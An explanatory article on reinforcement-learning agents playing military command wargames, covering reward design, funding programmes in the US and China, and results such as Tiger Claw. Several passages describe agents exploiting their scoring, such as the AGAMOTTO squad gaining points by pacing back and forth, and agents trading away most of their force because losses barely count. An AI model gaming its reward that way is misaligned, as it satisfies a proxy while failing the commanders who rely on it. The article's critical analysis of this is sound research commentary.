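# Reinforcement-learning agents in operational and campaign-level military wargames

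## What is a command-level wargame simulation, and how does an agent learn to play one?

A command-level wargame simulation is a computer model of combat in which the player commands formations (companies, brigades, fleets) and the computer works out how they move, whom they hit and what they lose. Armed forces use these models to train staffs and to compare plans before carrying them out. Since about 2018, defence organisations have also funded reinforcement-learning agents to play them. These agents are programs that learn to command by fighting thousands of simulated battles and repeating what scored well. By convention, the friendly side is called Blue and the opposing side Red.

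Nobody tells a reinforcement-learning agent how to fight, so it may find a plan that no officer would have thought of. The worry is that it might also settle on striking first, sacrifice units that a commander would refuse to sacrifice, or ignore civilians because its score doesn't count them. To judge whether that has happened, readers need to know what the simulation contained, how much the agent controlled, and what earned it points.

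### Wargames, strategy games and constructive simulations

In ordinary military usage, a wargame requires human players. NATO's wargaming handbook defines it by players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. The 2006 US joint definition, quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, is looser. It covers a simulation "by whatever means" of a military operation between two or more opposing forces, under set rules, data and procedures. In a manual wargame, officers move markers on a map, and umpires or printed tables determine the results. Some games use a computer model to determine part of the results, but people still command the forces.

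A commercial strategy game automates everything, and its designers wrote the rules to entertain. *StarCraft II*, in which players gather resources, build units and fight for a map in real time, matters most here because it runs fast and lets outside programs play. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the US Army Research Laboratory's search for a military simulator with realistic combat that ran faster than real time and could run many copies at once under a program's control. The researchers found none that met all their requirements, so they rebuilt a brigade attack, Tiger Claw, inside *StarCraft II* and also adapted a military simulator to run it.

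Military simulators of this type are constructive simulations, in which simulated people operate simulated equipment. Real people can give inputs but do not determine the outcomes, according to the defence reference site AcqNotes. In a live exercise, real soldiers use real equipment, and in a virtual one, real people sit in a simulated tank or cockpit. A constructive simulation calculates its results from modelled weapon ranges, speeds and damage, which makes it closer to war than *StarCraft II*, but it still contains only what somebody modelled. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army planning prototype of the same name. Soldiers in the prototype's simulator cannot take cover in buildings or call for artillery, so an agent that never shells a village there has not shown restraint.

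### The levels of command

Descriptions of these agents use the words "operational" and "campaign" freely. The fighting in the Solomon Islands in the Second World War shows how these levels differ from each other and from the tactical level. A battalion commander on Guadalcanal had tactical problems, such as where to site the machine guns and when to counter-attack. The commander responsible for the whole island had an operational problem. He had to decide which fights to accept or avoid, and where to send the next regiment, so that the separate battles together held the island. Admiral William Halsey's South Pacific command ran a campaign, in which it had to link one operation to the next, from Guadalcanal to Bougainville.

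The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Campaigning* (1997) describes tactics as defeating an enemy force by fighting at a specific time and place, and the operational level as deciding when, where, for what purpose and under what conditions to give or refuse battle. Doctrine places campaigns within the operational level, but "operational" and "campaign" are still worth distinguishing, because one large operation lasting days and a series of operations lasting months pose different problems to a planner. The Dupuy Institute's *The Hierarchy of Combat* (2019) gives several months, or even a year, as the usual length of a campaign. *Campaigning* uses the Solomons campaign as an example and puts its length at five months.

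Unit size is a rough guide to the level of war. The October 2022 edition of the U.S. Army manual *FM 3-0* counts both engagements and battles as tactical. Brigades and smaller units fight engagements, which last minutes or hours, while divisions and corps fight battles, which last days or months. The Army has since issued a newer edition, which Maxwell (2025) introduces in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*. By the 2022 standard, a simulated brigade attack is normally a tactical problem. The Marine Corps warns against relying on size alone, because in Somalia the actions of a single squad could have political effects. A better test for a simulation is what the agent gets to decide. If the designers have already fixed the battle, the objective and the forces, and the agent chooses only how to move and shoot, the problem is tactical even with a division on the map.

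Higher command also forbids some actions. In 1950 General MacArthur had orders not to bomb targets north of the Yalu River. A human commander understands roughly what such an order is for, but it constrains an agent only if a programmer writes it into the score or removes the forbidden action.

### How the agent learns

Corbett's prototype is a convenient example of reinforcement learning, partly because he publishes the whole score sheet and partly because the training failed. A Blue squad of about ten soldiers attacks a Red squad of similar size in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California.

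At each step, the simulator gives the agent an *observation*, here only the coordinates of its own position and its objective. The agent returns an *action*, such as a short move or a shot. The simulator works out the consequences and sends back a number called the *reward*. The reward function, which calculates this number, adds 5 points for destroying the Red squad and subtracts 5 for losing the Blue one. It also adds 0.45 for each Red soldier killed and subtracts 0.50 for each Blue soldier lost. A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy adds 0.002, and one that takes it farther away subtracts 0.0008. The cycle repeats until one squad is gone or 5,000 steps have passed. This complete run is called an *episode*.

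The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. Its settings are random at the start, so the squad wanders. As the agent gains experience, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high totals more likely. Eventually the developers freeze the policy and test it.

The total that the algorithm tries to raise is a discounted sum:

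G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, while γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Corbett sets it at 0.99, so a reward ten steps away counts for 0.90 of its value, a reward 100 steps away for about 0.37, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, use 0.93 for agents on a small hexagonal board, where a reward 100 steps away counts for only 0.0007 of its value. Discounting makes training more manageable, but it also makes the agent favor earlier rewards, which can affect how readily it attacks. The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. Black and Darken's agent picks a new objective only when all its surviving units have reached the old one, so a few steps can span a whole game.

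Corbett's baseline agent trained for 3.8 hours at 50 times normal speed. Its score levelled off, and it never destroyed the enemy squad. He attributes this to the training settling too early on a mediocre route. The scoring formula may explain it more specifically, because the algorithm raises whatever the formula counts, and the formula is someone's guess at what a commander wants. One variant averaged 8.20 points an episode with no kills and no losses. If that zero includes individual soldiers as well as whole squads, the points can only have come from the tiny rewards for getting closer, about 4,100 of them in an episode of at most 5,000 steps. Destroying the Red squad would have earned roughly 9.5 points, but it would have risked casualties and ended the episode. A squad can even earn points by pacing back and forth, since a step forward earns more than a step back loses.

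### The choice of opponent

An agent learns to beat the opponent it trains against, so the choice of Red matters nearly as much as the reward function. The simplest Red follows a script. Black and Darken's scripted Red compares the two sides' strength, takes an offensive or defensive posture, attacks any unit within range and otherwise heads for cities or enemies. They trained and tested their best agent against this script, using scenarios from the same random seeds both times. The agent averaged about 490 points, while the script averaged about −1 against itself. This is good evidence that the agent learned to beat this script in these scenarios, but very little evidence of how it would do against a human Red or even a different script.

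Commercial games come with a built-in computer player, or bot. The *StarCraft II* bot has ten levels, and the top one cheats by using information that players cannot see. Goecks and colleagues set the bot to attack all-out in some runs. An agent that faces only this kind of Red cannot learn what else an enemy might do when Blue holds back.

The third option is self-play, in which the agent fights copies of itself that improve as it does. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent, reached the highest competitive level of *StarCraft II* by combining self-play with imitation of human games. Small design choices also affect what an agent learns through self-play. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io, each new version of which trains against its most recent predecessors. When those predecessors chose their moves with some randomness, the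 new version learned mainly to punish random mistakes, so the developers made them always play their top-rated move. Self-play removes the dependence on one script, but nothing in it makes the copies fight more like a real enemy.

### Why command is hard for this method

*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) notes that a learning agent must solve three problems together: generalisation (coping with situations it has not met), exploration (trying enough different things) and credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a later reward). All three problems are harder at the command level.

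Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible moves. If each unit can stay put or move to one of six neighbouring hexagons, six units have about 118,000 joint moves in a turn, nine have about 40 million, and a hundred have a number 85 digits long. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) notes that large wargames involve hundreds or thousands of entities, but its own agents struggled with far fewer. Agents that moved units one by one did well on boards of up to five hexagons by five. On a ten-by-ten board with six or nine units a side, they averaged about −603 after 10 million training steps, far worse than the script. Their scores were still rising when training stopped, so more training would have helped, though it is not known how much.

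The usual remedy is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a higher-level policy sets tasks that lower-level policies or scripts carry out. In the agent that scored 490, a learned manager chose one of 49 areas for its group of units, and scripts handled the moving and shooting. The best plan available within the hierarchy, however, may not be the best plan overall. The hierarchy also makes it harder to say what the agent learned. The scripts attack any enemy within range, so the decision to open fire comes from the programmers rather than from anything the manager learned.

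Rewards come late at this level. Holding back a reserve may not produce a reward until after days of simulated fighting. By then, discounting has shrunk the reward, and hundreds of other decisions could have contributed to it. Developers therefore add small intermediate rewards, which carry the risk that Corbett's score sheet illustrates.

Commanders also work with hidden information, or "fog of war", so two situations that look identical may call for opposite actions depending on what the commander can't see. Some simulators model this, but Black and Darken's manager is given the strength of every unit on both sides, so its results don't measure command under uncertainty.

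Simulation speed also limits training. With 35 processors, Goecks and colleagues ran 12,800 *StarCraft II* battles a day, or about 8 million training steps. They considered this too slow because their agents needed more than 40 million steps. Military simulators are usually more detailed and slower. The Tiger Claw mission takes eight hours in real time, so running 12,800 battles one after another at that speed would take over eleven years. In late 2025, Black and Darken judged that reinforcement learning had yet to surpass human or hand-coded players in complex combat simulations for wargaming, despite its successes in *StarCraft II* and Go.

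### Agents and language models

A large language model can also play a commander, and military planners have taken an interest in such models. Corbett mentions Thunderforge, a US project that uses them to support theatre-level planning. A language model playing a commander reads a description of the situation and writes an order. Its choices come mainly from training on text, including much writing about war, rather than from playing the wargame. Developers also use reinforcement learning to refine language models, but normally on other tasks, such as giving useful answers or writing working code.

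Agents trained by reinforcement learning and language models therefore go wrong in different ways. If a simulator mistakenly lets tanks cross a cliff, an agent that fights there ten thousand times may well find the error and build its plan around it, but a language model playing the game once probably will not. A language model has been trained on plenty of text about what shelling does to a city, while an agent trained only in a simulator has learned about a city only as a hexagon worth some number of points. To make the agent fight differently, a developer changes the reward function and trains it again, whereas rewording the instructions may be enough to change what a language model does. For these reasons, evidence that language models escalate or hold back in wargames is poor evidence about agents trained by trial and error. Someone could also train a language model by reinforcement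 learning inside a wargame, in which case both the text and the game would influence its choices.

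## Who has paid for such agents, and at what level of command?

Armed forces paid for battle-planning software decades before a reinforcement-learning agent or a language model could play a battle. Several American projects from that period employed researchers who later turned to reinforcement learning, and some of them have explained what went wrong with those projects.

### The planners that came before

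The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, ran its JFACC programme in the late 1990s. It was named after the Joint Force Air Component Commander, the officer who directs the aircraft of all the services in a joint force. The prototypes recalculated aircraft routes and tasks as the air battle changed. At about the same time, the Army funded CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), which turned a commander's rough sketch of a battle into a synchronisation matrix, the timetable of what each unit does in each phase. It split large tasks into smaller ones and made some allowance for enemy interference.

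DARPA's next project, RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), began in the early 2000s. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes its purpose as estimating and anticipating what an opponent would do. RAID focused on small-unit fighting in cities against irregular forces, and it also proposed moves for the friendly side. Game-solving algorithms worked best of the methods the researchers tried.

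In the late 2000s, DARPA paid for COMPOEX (Conflict Modeling, Planning and Outcome Experimentation), a campaign-level tool that linked models of political, economic and social effects to models of the fighting so that senior officers and civilians could plan a large campaign. DARPA also paid for Deep Green, which was meant to forecast a battle and prepare options before the commander needed them. According to USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008), the university's Information Sciences Institute, one of the participants, had a $5.9 million share of Deep Green.

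Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, accept that planners of this kind tended to work once somebody had described the problem precisely. But a new weapon or tactic meant a long, expensive manual effort to rewrite the description and retune the program. In rule-based systems, each new rule could interact with the old ones in ways nobody had predicted. Optimisation systems kept needing more hand-written constraints, and in game-based systems the rules for legal moves became extremely convoluted. The researchers called the cost of building and maintaining these systems "unaffordable". They hoped that a learning agent could work out the problem from experience, with little or no manual programming.

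This judgement deserves some weight because Alexander Kott worked on RAID and is also an author of the 2021 report. But he and his colleagues were making the case for their own project, and they didn't mention that an agent can't learn about a new weapon until somebody has put it into the simulator, and that the agent then usually has to train again. Learning may only have moved the maintenance work from the planner to the simulator and the training run. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhengzhou University in China, makes nearly the same complaint about reinforcement learning that the Army's researchers made about the older planners. It argues that trained agents fit their training environment too closely and cope badly with new platforms, weapon parameters or deployments.

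### DARPA and the Air Force

By 2019, DARPA was running SI3-CMD (Serial Interactions in Imperfect Information Games Applied to Complex Military Decision Making) to extend game theory and AI to military decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. The methods had to handle deception, chance, very large numbers of options, and information that arrives piece by piece.

HRL Laboratories' *Wargaming at the Next Level* (2019) announced AGILE, a reinforcement-learning project under SI3-CMD for which Boeing would build the scenarios. HRL described "strategic battle management" and a system that would make high-level decisions on its own, but the only game it named was air combat between two pairs of aircraft.

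COMBAT (Constructive Machine-learning Battles with Adversary Tactics) came closer to a command-level wargame, and it had the agent command the enemy force. DARPA asked for proposals in the spring of 2020, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers eye embedding artificial intelligence (AI) into war games simulation* (2020). Contractors were to model a Red motor rifle brigade as a set of company-sized units, in a simulator of their choice. The agent's initial behaviour had to follow a 2016 Army publication on how Russian ground forces fight, and the agent was then to adapt to Blue's actions.

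DARPA's *Constructive Machine Learning Battles with Adversary Tactics* set out to create a Red force that human role-players could not easily imitate and that would push Blue to invent new tactics. This purpose makes it harder to judge what such agents learn. An officer can fairly object if a Blue agent sacrifices two companies to gain a hill, but the same behavior in a Red agent may serve DARPA's purpose.

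DARPA lists COMBAT as complete but gives no results. *COMBAT* (2023), from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, names the project lead and restates the aims. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether it met them. The sums were probably small. COMBAT was call number 8 under a DARPA announcement for exploratory AI projects. DARPA capped each award under call number 5, Gamebreaker, at $1 million, and the same cap probably applied to COMBAT because the two calls shared an announcement.

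In 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory ran a prize competition, the AI for Command Challenge, with the Pentagon's National Security Innovation Network (NSIN). It asked teams to build artificial players for *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial wargame. Scores depended on a player's performance against human-designed opponents, its speed, and its effectiveness across several scenarios. NSIN reports that there were five finalists and that a team called Gradient J won $100,000. Each finalist could also become eligible for a further $750,000 in small-business funding.

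Jeffery Hudack of the Air Force laboratory said the winner's agents achieved "competent results" in multiple scenarios, while NSIN's programme manager said that recent advances had "shattered expectations" about machines planning large operations. Hudack's description is safer, because NSIN announced no win rates, named no scenarios and described no plans. Outsiders therefore can't tell what level of command the agents exercised or whether they attacked first.

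Two other DARPA programmes aimed at large forces. Dynetics, a contractor on the air-combat programme ACE, claimed in ASDNews' *Dynetics Selected for the 2nd Phase of Darpa's Ace Program* (2022) that its AlphaMosaic system had selected air forces, planned strategy and executed tactics in the programme's first phase. SCEPTER, which DARPA opened in January 2022, sought machine-generated, campaign-scale plans, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA SCEPTER project seeks to develop battle planning for complex military engagements* (2022). Charles River Analytics alone received $4 million for SCEPTER's first phase and $9.9 million for its second, a total nearly 14 times the most that a Gamebreaker contractor could get.

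### Government laboratories

Government researchers published more than DARPA's contractors did in these programmes, but they studied smaller battles. The Army Research Laboratory worked mainly on a scenario called Tiger Claw. Narayanan and colleagues call it a brigade-scale battle, although it covers one task force's attack to clear the way for a division.

The same laboratory also built ARL Battlespace, a board game in which an air board lies over a land board. The pieces are soldiers, tanks, trucks, aeroplanes and flags (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022, *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*). Each piece sees only one square around it. A side wins by capturing the enemy's flags or destroying all the enemy's ground units, depending on which of the two games it is playing. The designers left out realistic terrain and weapons because they wanted to test reasoning under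 uncertainty and deception.

The agents in the Battlespace pilot study copied people and did not use reinforcement learning, though the report lists the method among its keywords. Five volunteers, in changing pairs, played 20 games against opponents that moved at random, and the researchers counted how often the volunteers chose each action. The agents then picked actions with the same frequencies. In 1,000 games against two random agents, two such agents won 84.5% of the flag games and 76.9% of the annihilation games. When the researchers broke the counts down by what a piece could see, the win rates rose to 89.4% and 82.3%. Random players facing each other won about half the time. Hung and colleagues left deep reinforcement learning to future work.

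Even so, this small experiment shows how a game's rules can encourage aggression. The agents did worse in the annihilation game because they shot more often and hit their own side, whose pieces had started in random positions. The rules also included a "ram" move that took a piece forward one square while attacking. Ramming was always better than simply advancing, so a player had no reason to move forward without attacking. If a later agent learns by trial and error to ram its way across that board, this rule will be enough to explain why.

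Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory started instead with a real military simulator that it maintains, JCATS (Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation). A JCATS user can control anything from one soldier to a task force on land, at sea and in the air. The simulator had two modes, and neither suited a learning agent. The interactive mode ran slowly enough for people to keep up, while the fast mode followed a script that nobody could change partway through. Livermore's programmers wrote an interface that let an outside program give new orders at full speed. *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, an undated page in the documentation for their Abmarl software, explains how they tested it.

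In the test, one infantry unit had to get through a maze of buildings and fences to a waypoint, knowing its own position but nothing about its surroundings. Because JCATS was still slow, the team first worked out the training settings on a crude 20-by-20 grid that ran 300 times faster. There the agent needed 2.5 million training steps when it lost points for invalid moves, such as walking into a barrier, but only 300,000 when it did not. The team then trained it in JCATS, using 256 copies of the simulator. The unit was heading in roughly the right direction after an hour, and could steer around particular obstacles after ten days and 136 million steps.

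Each step covered 50 simulated seconds, so the unit had about 215 simulated years of practice at crossing one village-sized maze. The run shows that the connection works and can operate for days without a fault. It provides very little evidence about command, because there were no other friendly units and the task was only navigation.

The Marine Corps work with Atlatl, a simple hexagon-based combat game from the Naval Postgraduate School, is the most interesting case for judging the level of command. Black and Darken say they ultimately want an agent that outperforms people and can advise military planners. In their later design, each learned manager directs three units, and they describe its decisions as operational or strategic. That description is partly justified, because the Marine Corps defines choosing where to fight as an operational decision. But the manager makes that choice for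 only three units, on a board where a city, if it is the only one, is a single hexagon worth 24 points a phase to whoever holds it. An operational commander also has to consider supply, reserves and the aims of the war.

### China

Narayanan and colleagues justified their project partly by citing reports that China was pursuing AI for command decisions and wargaming. The Chinese work with published results is either tactical or of unclear scale, and the most ambitious Chinese system is known mainly from press reports.

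*Method for making multi-attribute decisions in wargames by combining intuitionistic fuzzy numbers* (2021) describes an agent that plays the red side. Its designers wanted to fix two common problems, slow training and a low win rate against rule-based opponents, so they combined reinforcement learning with a method for ranking options on several criteria. Intuitionistic fuzzy numbers record how far an option meets a criterion and, separately, how far it fails to, which leaves room for doubt. The designers judged the combined agent "significantly more intelligent" than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. That claim concerns winning and learning speed, and doesn't show whether the red side fought in a way an officer would accept.

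A team at Nankai University built a hierarchical reinforcement-learning agent for air combat. When the levels of such an agent train together, they can all drift towards the same behaviour, leaving the agent with fewer skills. Designers usually avoid this by training the levels separately, but the levels then coordinate poorly. Nankai University's *IEEE T-Cyber 基于“局部联合优化”的智能空中博弈分层决策算法PJOH* (2025) describes a way to train them partly together. The resulting agent won at least 71% of its games in cross-play against rival algorithms and took first place among the algorithms in one event of China's seventh national wargaming contest. These are respectable results for a tactical agent, but they come from contests with other programs and are weak evidence of how it would do against a human air commander.

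The system that attracted headlines belongs to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, reported for the *South China Morning Post* that researchers at the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang had built a "virtual commander". It leads simulated wars but is confined to the laboratory, since China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. BGR (2024) repeated the story that June. So did EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, which named the project's leader as Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer, and quoted his team on testing plans in simulation. Both articles rely on Chen's, so the three do not corroborate one another.

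If the reports are right, the virtual commander works at a higher level of command than any of the agents with published results, because it stands in for a commander of joint operations. But it is doubtful evidence about reinforcement learning, because its designers modelled it on human officers, including their experience, habits of thought, personality and weaknesses. If it struck first in a simulated war, it might be copying an officer rather than applying what it had learned by trial and error.

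### Programmes from 2025 and 2026

The newest American work uses language models near the top of the command hierarchy, as in Thunderforge, and reinforcement learning at the bottom, as in Corbett's AGAMOTTO prototype. AGAMOTTO belongs to the Army's programme for new command-and-control software, which requires a built-in simulation tool. Corbett allowed six hours for training, because squad and platoon leaders rarely have longer to plan, and used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. All five versions of the training he tried finished in time, but none produced a satisfactory attack. He now proposes to have the agent improve the leader's own plan, but has not yet tested this.

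Huang and colleagues' system, also from 2026, goes further and uses language models to do the planning. Compared with a simpler language-model planner, it raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7%. That comparison did not include a trained agent, so it doesn't show whether language models or trained agents plan better. The system produces routes and coordinated actions for individual platforms, which Huang and colleagues call operational plans but most officers would call tactics.

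Some officials still want a reinforcement-style planner for large forces. A US small-business solicitation, posted on the contracting site G2Xchange by June 2026, calls for an engine that learns both sides' strategies through self-play and scales to thousands of land, sea and air assets. The engine must beat expert planners, run on ordinary workstations and produce plans a commander can understand. Its most important test is whether it defeats experienced red teams.

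The solicitation also calls for approximate Nash equilibria in zero-sum games. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side loses, the other gains. This makes the mathematics much easier, but it rules out any outcome that is bad for both sides, such as a wider war that both governments would regret. If Blue loses points for civilian deaths, Red must gain the same number.

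### The scale of the published work

The table lists the main efforts by date, with the undated one last. The level of command is a judgement based on what the agent decides and the size of its force.

| Effort and date | Funder or host | Public money | Simulator and forces | Level | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI3-CMD, under way by 2019 | DARPA | None found | HRL's example: two aircraft against two | All levels in aim, tactical in the example | Aims |
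| Tiger Claw, from October 2019 | Army Research Laboratory | None found | *StarCraft II* and OpSim; one task force | Tactical | Scores, losses, some behaviour |
| COMBAT, from 2020, now complete | DARPA | None found; $1 million cap per award likely | Contractor's choice; Red brigade of company-sized units | Mainly tactical | Aims |
| ARL Battlespace, October 2020 to September 2021 | Army Research Laboratory | None found | Its own board game; single pieces | Tactical | Win rates and choice of moves, for agents that copied people |
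| AI for Command Challenge, 2021 | Air Force Research Laboratory and NSIN | $100,000 prize; possible $750,000 awards | *Command: Modern Operations*; forces not stated | Not stated | Winner and general praise |
| AlphaMosaic, second phase from 2022 | DARPA | None found | Large air force | Operational, on the company's account | Company's claim |
| SCEPTER, from 2022 | DARPA | $13.9 million to one contractor | Campaign-sized forces | Campaign | Contractor's account of its approach |
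| PLA virtual commander, reported 2024 | National Defence University, China | None found | Joint-operations simulation | Operational or higher | Press reports |
| Atlatl manager, 2025 | US Marine Corps and Naval Postgraduate School | None found | Atlatl; three units per manager | Operational in form, tactical in size | Method and scores |
| Nankai air-combat agent, 2025 | Nankai University; funder not stated | None found | Air-combat simulation | Tactical | Method and win rates |
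| AGAMOTTO, 2026 | US Army | None found | RIDE simulator; squad of about ten | Tactical | Reward function and scores |
| Self-play planner, solicitation posted by June 2026 | US small-business research funding | None found | Thousands of assets wanted | Tactical to operational | Requirements |
| JCATS interface, undated | Lawrence Livermore (US Department of Energy) | None found | JCATS; one infantry unit | Tactical | Route and training time |

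Six of these efforts have a public record of what an agent did: Tiger Claw, ARL Battlespace, the Atlatl manager, the Nankai agent, AGAMOTTO and the JCATS interface. None of them fully reaches the operational level, and none comes near a campaign. The Atlatl manager is the closest because of the kind of choice it makes, but it involves three units, compared with thousands of assets in the 2026 solicitation. COMPOEX, built in the late 2000s, was designed for campaigns, while the published experiments with learning agents cover much smaller fights.

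COMBAT and the AI for Command Challenge ended without a public description of any strategy. DARPA's summary of SI3-CMD describes none either, although its contractors may have described some in their own papers. The strategies may be secret, or the agents may never have learned anything worth describing. Either way, the lack of reported first strikes or massacres in these programmes is not evidence that the agents showed restraint. The missing descriptions matter most for COMBAT, because its Red brigade was free to depart from doctrine and would have been a good place to look for plans that no officer would have written.

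## What did the US Army's simulated brigade commander learn?

Tiger Claw is a fictional attack that military experts wrote at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia. As Narayanan and colleagues describe it, a Blue task force must cross a dry river bed called the Thar Thar Wadi, destroy the Red force defending it and seize Objective Lion on the far side. Vehicles can cross the wadi at only two to four points, depending on the published version.

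Blue has Abrams tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles, artillery, scouts, drones and attack helicopters. Red has mechanised infantry, tanks, artillery, anti-tank weapons and helicopters. The experts also wrote a likely plan for each side, so the Army Research Laboratory could compare its agents with those plans.

The scenario begins after higher command has ordered the attack, so the agent never decides whether to start a war. *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022) adds that Red is occupying a neutral city. Neither version of the scenario awards or deducts points for what happens to the city.

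### One battle in two simulators

For the *StarCraft II* version, the researchers disguised the game's science-fiction pieces as military units. A "siege tank" became an Abrams, and a flying "Banshee" became an attack helicopter. They took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the operation order. They had to estimate how much damage each unit could do and absorb, and chose values that would make the fight hard for both sides. If helicopters decide the battle, those estimates may be part of the reason.

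OpSim, the second simulator, is a military planning tool. Cole Engineering Services built it in 2018 to work inside the Army's command-post software and compare plans quickly. It tracks fuel, ammunition and partial damage, and each unit detects only the enemies its own sensors can pick up. The agent gives units simple orders, such as to move left, speed up, fire or call for artillery.

The two versions also score the battle differently. In *StarCraft II*, Blue gains 10 points for each unit that crosses the wadi and loses 10 for each that retreats across it. It gains 10 for destroying a Red unit and loses 10 when Red destroys one of its own. In OpSim, Blue gains 0.5 points when a Red unit is damaged and 1 point when one is destroyed, and it loses the same amounts for damage to or destruction of its own units. Blue also loses 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between it and its goal.

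An imagined battle shows what these formulas reward. It uses the 16 Blue and 17 Red units that *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) lists for the *StarCraft II* version. Twelve Blue units cross the wadi. Blue destroys ten Red units and loses six of its own, and the surviving units on both sides are undamaged. The battle lasts 300 steps. Blue is on average 10 km from its goal for the first 100 steps and 2 km away for the other 200.

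| Event | *StarCraft II* points | OpSim points |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve Blue units cross | +120 | 0 |
| Ten Red units destroyed | +100 | +10 |
| Six Blue units lost | −60 | −6 |
| Distance from the goal | 0 | −14 |
| **Total** | **+160** | **−10** |
| Total if Blue waits 10 km away and nobody fights | 0 | −30 |

Both formulas reward attacking over waiting, but for different reasons. In *StarCraft II*, losing a unit carries no net penalty if it crosses first, because it then scores zero, the same as a unit that never moved. If it destroys even one Red unit before dying, Blue comes out ahead.

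OpSim gives no reward for the crossing itself but penalizes delay. Fifty more steps of reconnaissance 10 km from the goal would reduce the score by 5 points, as much as losing five units. This calculation applies the distance penalty once to the whole force. If the simulator applied it to every unit separately, the pressure to hurry would be much greater.

### The StarCraft II agents

The first *StarCraft II* agent trained on 8,000 battles against a bot that followed hand-written rules. In 100 test battles, the agent scored slightly higher and lost fewer Blue units than one person did in 10 battles. Goecks and colleagues cite this result to support their conclusion that reinforcement learning can outperform people without any prior knowledge of the task.

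Ten games by one player are too few to support that conclusion. Narayanan and colleagues call the player's standard "competent", but one competent player may be much better or worse than another. The agent had also practised thousands of times on the same map against the same kind of opponent. The comparison shows that the agent learned to play this scenario far better than the random player the researchers also tested. It can't show that the agent would beat officers in general, or even this player after more practice.

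The laboratory's follow-up gave a less favorable result. Waytowich and colleagues trained four new agents on about 112,000 battles, 14 times as many as before. Two learned from scratch, and two had help from a recording of one human game. The agents with the recording first took over near its end, with most of the battle already won. Each time an agent had played at least 50 battles with scores similar to the human's, its starting point moved back by 20% of the recording, until it was playing the whole battle. In each pair, one agent received an image of the battlefield that included the terrain, and the other received only a list of numbers about the units.

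The last column of the table applies the *StarCraft II* formula to the average losses and leaves out points for crossing.

| Commander | Blue units lost | Red units destroyed | Points from losses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | +142.0 |
| Guided agent, with terrain | 2.94 | 13.17 | +102.3 |
| Guided agent, without terrain | 10.66 | 13.08 | +24.2 |
| Agent from scratch, with terrain | 13.57 | 15.02 | +14.5 |
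| Agent from scratch, without terrain | 11.22 | 12.33 | +11.1 |

The agents that learned from scratch destroyed most of Red but lost most of Blue. They traded units almost one for one, so any large positive score must have come from crossing the wadi. A commander who lost 13 or 14 of 16 units would have little left to hold Objective Lion. The formula doesn't reflect this, because a surviving unit affects the score only by not counting as a loss.

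Waytowich and colleagues say their best agent matched the human expert. It matched the human on Blue losses, but it left about four Red units alive on average, while the human left none. It also moved its helicopters more than three times as far as the human did and its tanks nearly four times as far. They acknowledge that the extra movement could have used more fuel, which the score doesn't count.

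Some of the poor results may come from the training algorithm. The agents in the table were trained with A3C, in which many copies of the agent play at once and pool what they learn. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2024) compared A3C with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. On Tiger Claw, the PPO agent scored significantly higher after about 134,000 battles than the A3C agent did after about 376,000. Reinforcement learning could therefore do better on this map than the heavy losses in 2022 suggest.

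In the battle that Dabholkar and colleagues examined most closely, the PPO agent destroyed most of Red in the first 100 steps and then mostly stood still. The helicopters were crucial to winning. The agent had very few alternatives to attacking early, so this behavior is weak evidence that it learned to prefer fast attacks. It could order each group of units either to do nothing or to move to one of nine areas while attacking any enemy within range on the way, so it could not make a group advance without firing.

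The same researchers also built a defensive scenario at Fort Irwin in California, partly to see whether Blue would learn to defend. They removed the points for gaining ground and programmed Red to seek out Blue. The agent went out and pursued Red's units aggressively. This is more interesting than the attack across the wadi, because here the agent earned no points for advancing. But it still earned 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and nothing for protecting Fort Irwin, so the scoring did not favour a defence that held the ground without destroying much of Red. In both scenarios, small, deliberate changes to the agents' inputs usually led to much worse decisions.

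Goecks and Waytowich tested a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, on Tiger Claw. It gave each unit one order at the start and never changed it. Even without human feedback, its plans from written descriptions scored higher on average than all four agents from 2022. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. The language model's plans lost more Blue units than the agents did and destroyed about as many Red ones, so under the scoring formula the extra points can only have come from getting more units across the wadi. The higher scores therefore reflect the weight given to crossing more than they reflect generalship.

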